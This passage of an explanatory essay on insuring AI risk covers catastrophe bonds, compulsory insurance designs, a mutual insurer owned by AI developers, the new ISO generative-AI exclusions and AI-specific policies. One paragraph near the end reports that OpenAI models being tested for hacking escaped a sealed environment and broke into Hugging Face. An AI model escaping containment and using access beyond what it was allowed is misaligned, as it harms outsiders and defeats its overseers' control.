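Ordinary insurers have good reasons to avoid such risks. When they enter a new market, they usually sell small policies and use the resulting claims to work out what to charge. They cannot do this with a disaster that may happen once or never. They also rely on most customers not having a claim at the same time, but a failure in one widely used model could affect customers everywhere. Trout says existing policies almost always exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. After talking to insurers, he concluded that a few might sell cover of up to a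 few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects that AI companies would struggle to find an insurer for cover above $500 million.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds to fill the gap. Investors in these bonds receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that several arrangements may be needed, including catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, and government support for the largest losses.

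### Two kinds of compulsory insurance

Trout compares two laws that would make AI companies buy insurance. The first would also apply to deployers, the companies that use AI models in their products or work. He thinks this law would achieve little but the second could work.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
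| What the policy covers | Many kinds of harm, including small accidents | Specified catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude the specified catastrophes |
| Captives | Allowed | Barred |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum rating | High rating required |

Under the broad law, insurers would compete for many customers, spend little time on each, and exclude catastrophes wherever they could. The largest AI companies would use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A captive insures only its parent, so it does nothing to make rival AI companies cooperate. It is also not independent enough to refuse cover or demand changes.

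Under the narrow law, an insurer would have a few customers with very large policies, so inspecting them closely would be worth the expense. It would have to study the risk before any claims came in. If the annual premium were 10% of the policy limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. Trout thinks the major developers could afford such premiums, and suggests lower requirements for smaller developers.

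Few ordinary insurers would sell such a policy, so the government would have to help make it available. Trout would encourage AI companies to form a mutual insurer. If they did not, the government could make insurers form a pool like the one for nuclear power. He expects a pool to charge more and do less to prevent accidents than a mutual would.

Even $2 billion is small compared with the disasters in question. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $50 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, well above its cost, but reduces the expected claims on a $2 billion policy by only $2 million. A $2 million discount would not persuade a company to spend $10 million on the precaution. The company would still be liable for the other $48 billion, but Trout's argument is that companies neglect such risks.

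Trout expects precautions against moderate catastrophes to help prevent worse ones too. He believes that, beyond some point, larger potential losses would not make companies or insurers much more careful, but he offers no evidence for where that point lies.

### How a mutual of AI companies would work

In September 2026, Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani argued in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that the courts are too slow to manage AI's growing risks. Most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual insurer would instead enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research.

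Trout's earlier articles explain how the arrangement would work. Each company would pay a premium based on how risky its systems were and how widely it used them. The members would elect the board, but no single company would control it. Members could lend engineers to the mutual, which would assess each member's systems and set conditions for cover. If one member caused a disaster, the mutual would pay from the common fund, so the others would have a reason to object to reckless behaviour beforehand. If claims stayed low, the members would get the surplus back. American law already exempts insurers from many competition rules, though the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a rival.

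Nuclear power offers some support for this idea. American plants already had liability cover from an investor-owned pool at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Afterwards, the operators created a mutual and a safety institute, and they now must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals are better at getting an industry to cooperate. But the operators had also just seen that one accident could hurt them all, and AI companies have had no comparable shock.

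Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed a simpler alternative in Lawfare. If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible AI company could pay, the other leading companies would jointly have to pay the rest. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) explains that each company would then benefit from sharing its safety tools, because its rivals' accidents could cost it money.

Trout doubts that this would be enough. Since 1975, American nuclear operators have had to contribute to one another's losses after a major accident, yet they did not police one another effectively until after Three Mile Island. A company can easily ignore a payment it may never owe, but it must pay a mutual's premium every year.

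### Objections to these proposals

A mutual would still have to price the risk. Its members' engineers would know more about AI than most insurers or government officials, but they have never seen the disasters they would be pricing. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the American government already requires insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. Trout also favours such exercises, because insurers have done worst with dangers they had not considered. These exercises can estimate the damage from a particular attack, but the premium also depends on how likely the attack is, which is much harder to estimate.

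Competitors may also struggle to judge one another fairly. They might go easy on a member because they expect the same treatment later, or use safety as an excuse to burden a newcomer. A mutual with only five or six members would have few disinterested votes. The members might also all overestimate the safety of their technology and agree to set their premiums too low. Trout would address this by requiring a high financial rating, so that an outside agency would check whether the mutual could pay its claims. But the agency, like the mutual, would have no record of past AI disasters to work from.

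Another worry is that insurers would lobby for weaker liability laws to reduce what they pay out. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people push for stronger laws, and that courts often award more when the defendant has insurance. He also cites a study that found little evidence that insurers had much influence on the major American tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. That is reassuring about ordinary insurers, but a mutual would belong to AI companies, which have their own reasons to lobby against liability.

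Private insurance might also discourage governments from developing their own expertise in AI. Trout considers this a reasonable concern, but says that private and public regulation can support each other. The nuclear industry's safety institute once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. This worked because the regulator could revoke the company's licence. A mutual of AI companies would probably need a similarly powerful regulator behind it.

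Mark Geistfeld, a scholar of tort law, argues that strict liability, which Lior and Trout both favour for at least some AI accidents, duplicates insurance that many victims already have. Their health, disability or property insurance would pay for their losses, but strict liability makes companies provide a second layer of cover, which customers pay for through higher prices. The objection is strongest for ordinary product accidents, where the people who pay those prices are also the ones who get hurt. It is weaker for catastrophes, because many victims would never have bought the product and existing insurance excludes much of the damage. Trout would apply strict liability only to a narrow set of catastrophes, which avoids most of the duplication.

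## What insurers are doing about AI

Lior followed her theoretical work with *E/Insuring the AI Age* (2025), for which she interviewed underwriters, brokers and insured companies that use AI. She asked whether AI needs its own kind of policy, how underwriting should change, whether existing policies leave gaps, and what legislators should do.

Underwriters had few past AI losses to base prices on. *Insuring the AI Age* (Lior and Madhok, 2025), a summary for the insurance broker WTW, reports that underwriters compared AI accidents with older claims over software and hacking, and worked through hypothetical scenarios. Some insurers were building their own records of lawsuits and near misses. Applicants could expect questions about whether AI makes decisions for them, how they prevent bias, and whether a person can overrule the system, and good answers could get them better terms.

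Underwriters generally wanted a person to approve important decisions. They were less willing to cover fully autonomous systems, and those who did often set lower coverage limits or strict conditions. This looks like the loss prevention that the theory predicts, but part of the reason is legal. A person's approval makes an accident look like human error, which ordinary policies already cover. Some scholars call this person a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame without being able to prevent much harm.

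Brokers mostly told clients that their existing policies were enough. The people Lior interviewed expected this to change once governments regulated AI and imposed large fines. *Unveiling the Quasi-Regulatory Landscape* (Lior, Madhok and Calam, 2025) gives the European Union's AI Act as the main example. But according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the EU has since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. It has also withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability, so some of the expected pressure has not arrived.

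Interviews can show what insurers ask their customers, but not whether those questions made the customers safer. People in insurance also have reason to describe their industry as careful. Lior published in spring 2025, before American insurers began filing to exclude AI from their standard policies.

### Silent cover

Most policies that pay for AI accidents do not mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. If a robot injures a visitor, the owner's general liability policy may pay because it covers injuries to visitors. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide from one of the largest commercial insurers, explains that most AI losses lead to familiar kinds of claims. A payroll fraud that uses a faked voice, for example, is still a crime loss.

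Silent cover creates moral hazard and does little to regulate customers, because the premium does not depend on how carefully they use AI. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. AIUC and others estimated in a July 2026 report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in unpriced silent cover. AIUC has a commercial interest in this estimate because it sells explicit AI cover, but Lockton Re's finding is consistent with it.

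Customers cannot be sure that silent cover will pay, either. For example, a company's cyber policy may not cover a break-in by its AI agent into someone else's network if the policy defines a "user" as only an employee or contractor.

### The new exclusions

In January 2026, American insurers could begin using three standard exclusions for generative AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard wording insurers use across the country, wrote them as optional additions to general liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes what each one removes:

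| ISO form | Losses excluded if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The definition of generative AI is broad. *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, a guide for builders by the law firm Cohen Seglias, quotes it as covering systems that are trained on data and can create "content or responses", such as text, images or code. Under the broadest form of the exclusion, a builder who uses AI for only one estimate could lose cover for a claim to which that estimate contributed.

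W.R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, wrote an even broader exclusion. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents, quotes it as applying to actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". A firm could therefore lose cover over something its supplier did, or because someone suing it merely alleged that AI was involved. Courts may limit this, because they generally interpret exclusions narrowly. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* also notes that an insurer may still have to defend a lawsuit in which only some of the allegations involve AI.

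*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) lists Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among the insurers that had filed to use the ISO exclusions or their own versions by April 2026. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups and cites a report that state regulators approved over 80% of requests. But an insurer that files an exclusion may never use it, and AIG said it had no current plans to do so.

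The most widely quoted figure, 2,369 exclusion records in force, comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace that searched filings with state regulators up to the end of July 2026. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage found 4,078 records in all, up from none in mid-2025. The records are state-level filings, so one insurer filing the same exclusion in 40 states could account for 40 of them before adding it to any policy. The September headline about "thousands of CGL policies" (commercial general liability) therefore mistook filings for policies. The count also leaves out exclusions used by insurers outside the state-licensed market.

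Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, expects insurers to start using the exclusions soon. Insurance Journal (2026) adds that it may not be clear how widely insurers are using them until policies come up for renewal.

### Does refusing cover make firms safer?

CSIS calls insurers' AI exclusions regulation "by withdrawal". For a large company that can pay for the harm it causes, an exclusion only removes the moral hazard of being covered by policies that don't mention AI. But an exclusion makes a small AI developer judgment-proof again, meaning it can't pay the damages it would owe, so anyone it seriously injures may get little.

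Refusing cover works better as regulation if the firm can regain cover by becoming safer. The ISO exclusions don't provide for this. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's guide, gives the example of an error in an AI-assisted drawing that contributes to a structural failure. The insurer may refuse to pay even if the builder's staff had reviewed and approved the drawing. Lior's underwriters wanted this kind of human check, but under the exclusion it doesn't help the builder get cover. The surest way to keep cover is to avoid generative AI, and a builder that does use it has a reason not to disclose it.

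Trades Coverage found no separate policy from state-licensed insurers that would restore the cover contractors lose. By contrast, when insurers removed hacking from general policies, customers could at least buy cyber insurance. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money when companies can buy cover, but his point also matters for safety, because a firm that does not know which uses of AI are covered can hardly change its behaviour to stay covered.

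Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* suggests that the withdrawal could lead to stronger safety standards, which would make both companies and insurers more comfortable. CSIS expects it to slow the use of AI, because many businesses cannot take on activities they cannot insure. There is little sign of a slowdown yet. In a ServiceTitan survey, the share of building contractors who said AI had measurably affected their business rose from 17% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. But most exclusions were probably too new to affect the answers, and some contractors may not know their policies contain one.

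Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think the pessimism about whether firms will be able to buy AI cover is unwarranted, because the market will supply it as it has for earlier kinds of liability. Abraham can hold this view and still doubt that the insurance will make firms safer.

### Policies written for AI

Some insurers offer the kind of bargain the theory describes. Munich Re has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on a target, such as an accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays if the AI system falls short. Data Science Conversations, a podcast, describes a credit card fraud detection system with a 99.9% performance guarantee. Munich Re has to assess such a system before guaranteeing it, and comparing its later performance with the target shows whether it got worse. But customers already demand accurate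 fraud detection, so this is where Trout expects insurers to add the least.

Armilla, which sells policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, covers false or inaccurate output, poor performance and breaches of regulations. Before selling a policy, it assesses how a system was trained and tested and how the customer will use it. It insures each customer for up to $25 million.

AIUC's policy comes closest to continuous supervision. Customers must meet its AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, with outside testing every three months. They can buy up to $50 million of cover. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

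Larger insurers are moving more cautiously. Beazley's underwriters ask about a customer's AI governance as a condition of cover, and CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

It is unclear how much a better safeguard lowers the price of any of these policies. Lior and Madhok say that good governance can improve an applicant's terms, but they give no figures. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* argues that underwriters cannot yet connect test results to expected claims. The rate at which a chatbot invents facts, for instance, changes with the questions, the tester and the version of the model. An insurer can still refuse to cover a system that scores badly, but it has little basis for giving a 10% discount to one that scores slightly better than another.

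The article also objects that Armilla and AIUC both test AI systems and insure them, so their test results are not independent. Having money at stake gives them a reason to test honestly, and AIUC uses outside testers. But AIUC also needs customers, and it wrote the standard those customers have to meet.

No study has yet linked these policies to fewer AI incidents. Comparing insured and uninsured companies would not show whether the policies reduce incidents, because the companies willing to undergo testing may already be safer, like the drivers who let insurers monitor them. The effects of the exclusions might be easier to study because companies renew their policies on different dates. Some will lose cover months before similar companies do, much as the Texas drillers had to post bonds at different times.

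### The largest developers

These policies are mostly for deployers, and their limits are far too low for the companies that build the leading models. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Anthropic is using its own funds to pay a $1.5 billion settlement in one copyright case. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, said the industry did not yet have enough capacity for such companies.

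Both developers have reportedly considered setting up captives. Google, Microsoft and Meta already use them for some of their cyber and platform risks. A captive can help a company set money aside for claims, but it adds no outside check.

Developers also pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a company pays $50,000 a year for a model and a mistake by the model costs it $2 million, it can recover at most $50,000 from OpenAI. OpenAI and several other developers protect customers against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, but not against claims for injury, discrimination or defamation.

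These contracts weaken insurers' influence over developers. A deployer's insurer can ask for human checks or limit what an AI agent may do, but it usually cannot inspect the underlying model. It could require customers to use a safer model, but there are only a few leading suppliers, and the insurer may not be able to tell whose model is safest.

The limits in these contracts do not bind people who never signed one. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped from a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full record of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for the wider community's defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote its report. Trout's case for insuring developers is about this kind of harm to outsiders, for which developers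 also have the least cover.

### What the law lets insurers demand

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large AI developers to report on their work and protects employees who raise concerns. An underwriter can compare a developer's reports with its insurance application and make the promised safeguards a condition of cover. But better reporting does not by itself increase what a developer owes after an accident, so the law gives developers little new reason to buy insurance. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have made developers more clearly liable for certain catastrophes.

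A bipartisan draft bill in Congress from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside auditors every six months. It would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, which might affect laws like California's. Insurers would gain regular audits but could lose disclosures that state laws require.

CSIS proposes four ways to support the market. It would start with a national database of AI incidents, partly because that is the cheapest of the four. Companies could report ordinary failures anonymously, as pilots report near misses, but would have to report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure. Insurers could then see which failures are common and what they cost. If the reports also recorded which safeguards were in place, insurers could offer discounts for those that work. CSIS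 would keep the reports out of lawsuits, which should make companies more willing to file them.

It also proposes that state and federal officials agree on how broad exclusions should be and require insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's required such declarations for cyber risks from 2019. An insurer that has declared that it covers AI has more reason to ask how its customers use AI. Some insurers would exclude AI instead, as happened with cyber, but their customers would at least know to look for AI coverage elsewhere.

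For catastrophes, CSIS suggests government support above two layers of private money. The AIUC report sketches a first layer of about $500 million and then an industry fund in the low tens of billions. Because this would limit their losses, insurers could sell larger policies, and they would have more reason to inspect a customer with $500 million at stake than one with $25 million. Cheap government support could create moral hazard of its own, so CSIS would make the industry pay first.

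CSIS's last proposal is that governments license private organisations to check AI systems against agreed standards. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, paid for the CSIS report. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 to license up to five such organisations in a voluntary trial from July 2027. An insurer without its own AI experts could then require a certificate from one of these organisations before selling a policy.

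The certificates would also affect liability. In Connecticut they would count as evidence in a company's favour, while a bill in Ohio would have courts presume that a certified company is not liable for the risks the certificate covers. To overcome that presumption, a plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as deliberately hiding a danger. Insurers would then expect to pay fewer claims against certified companies and could charge them less, even if those companies' systems caused just as much harm.
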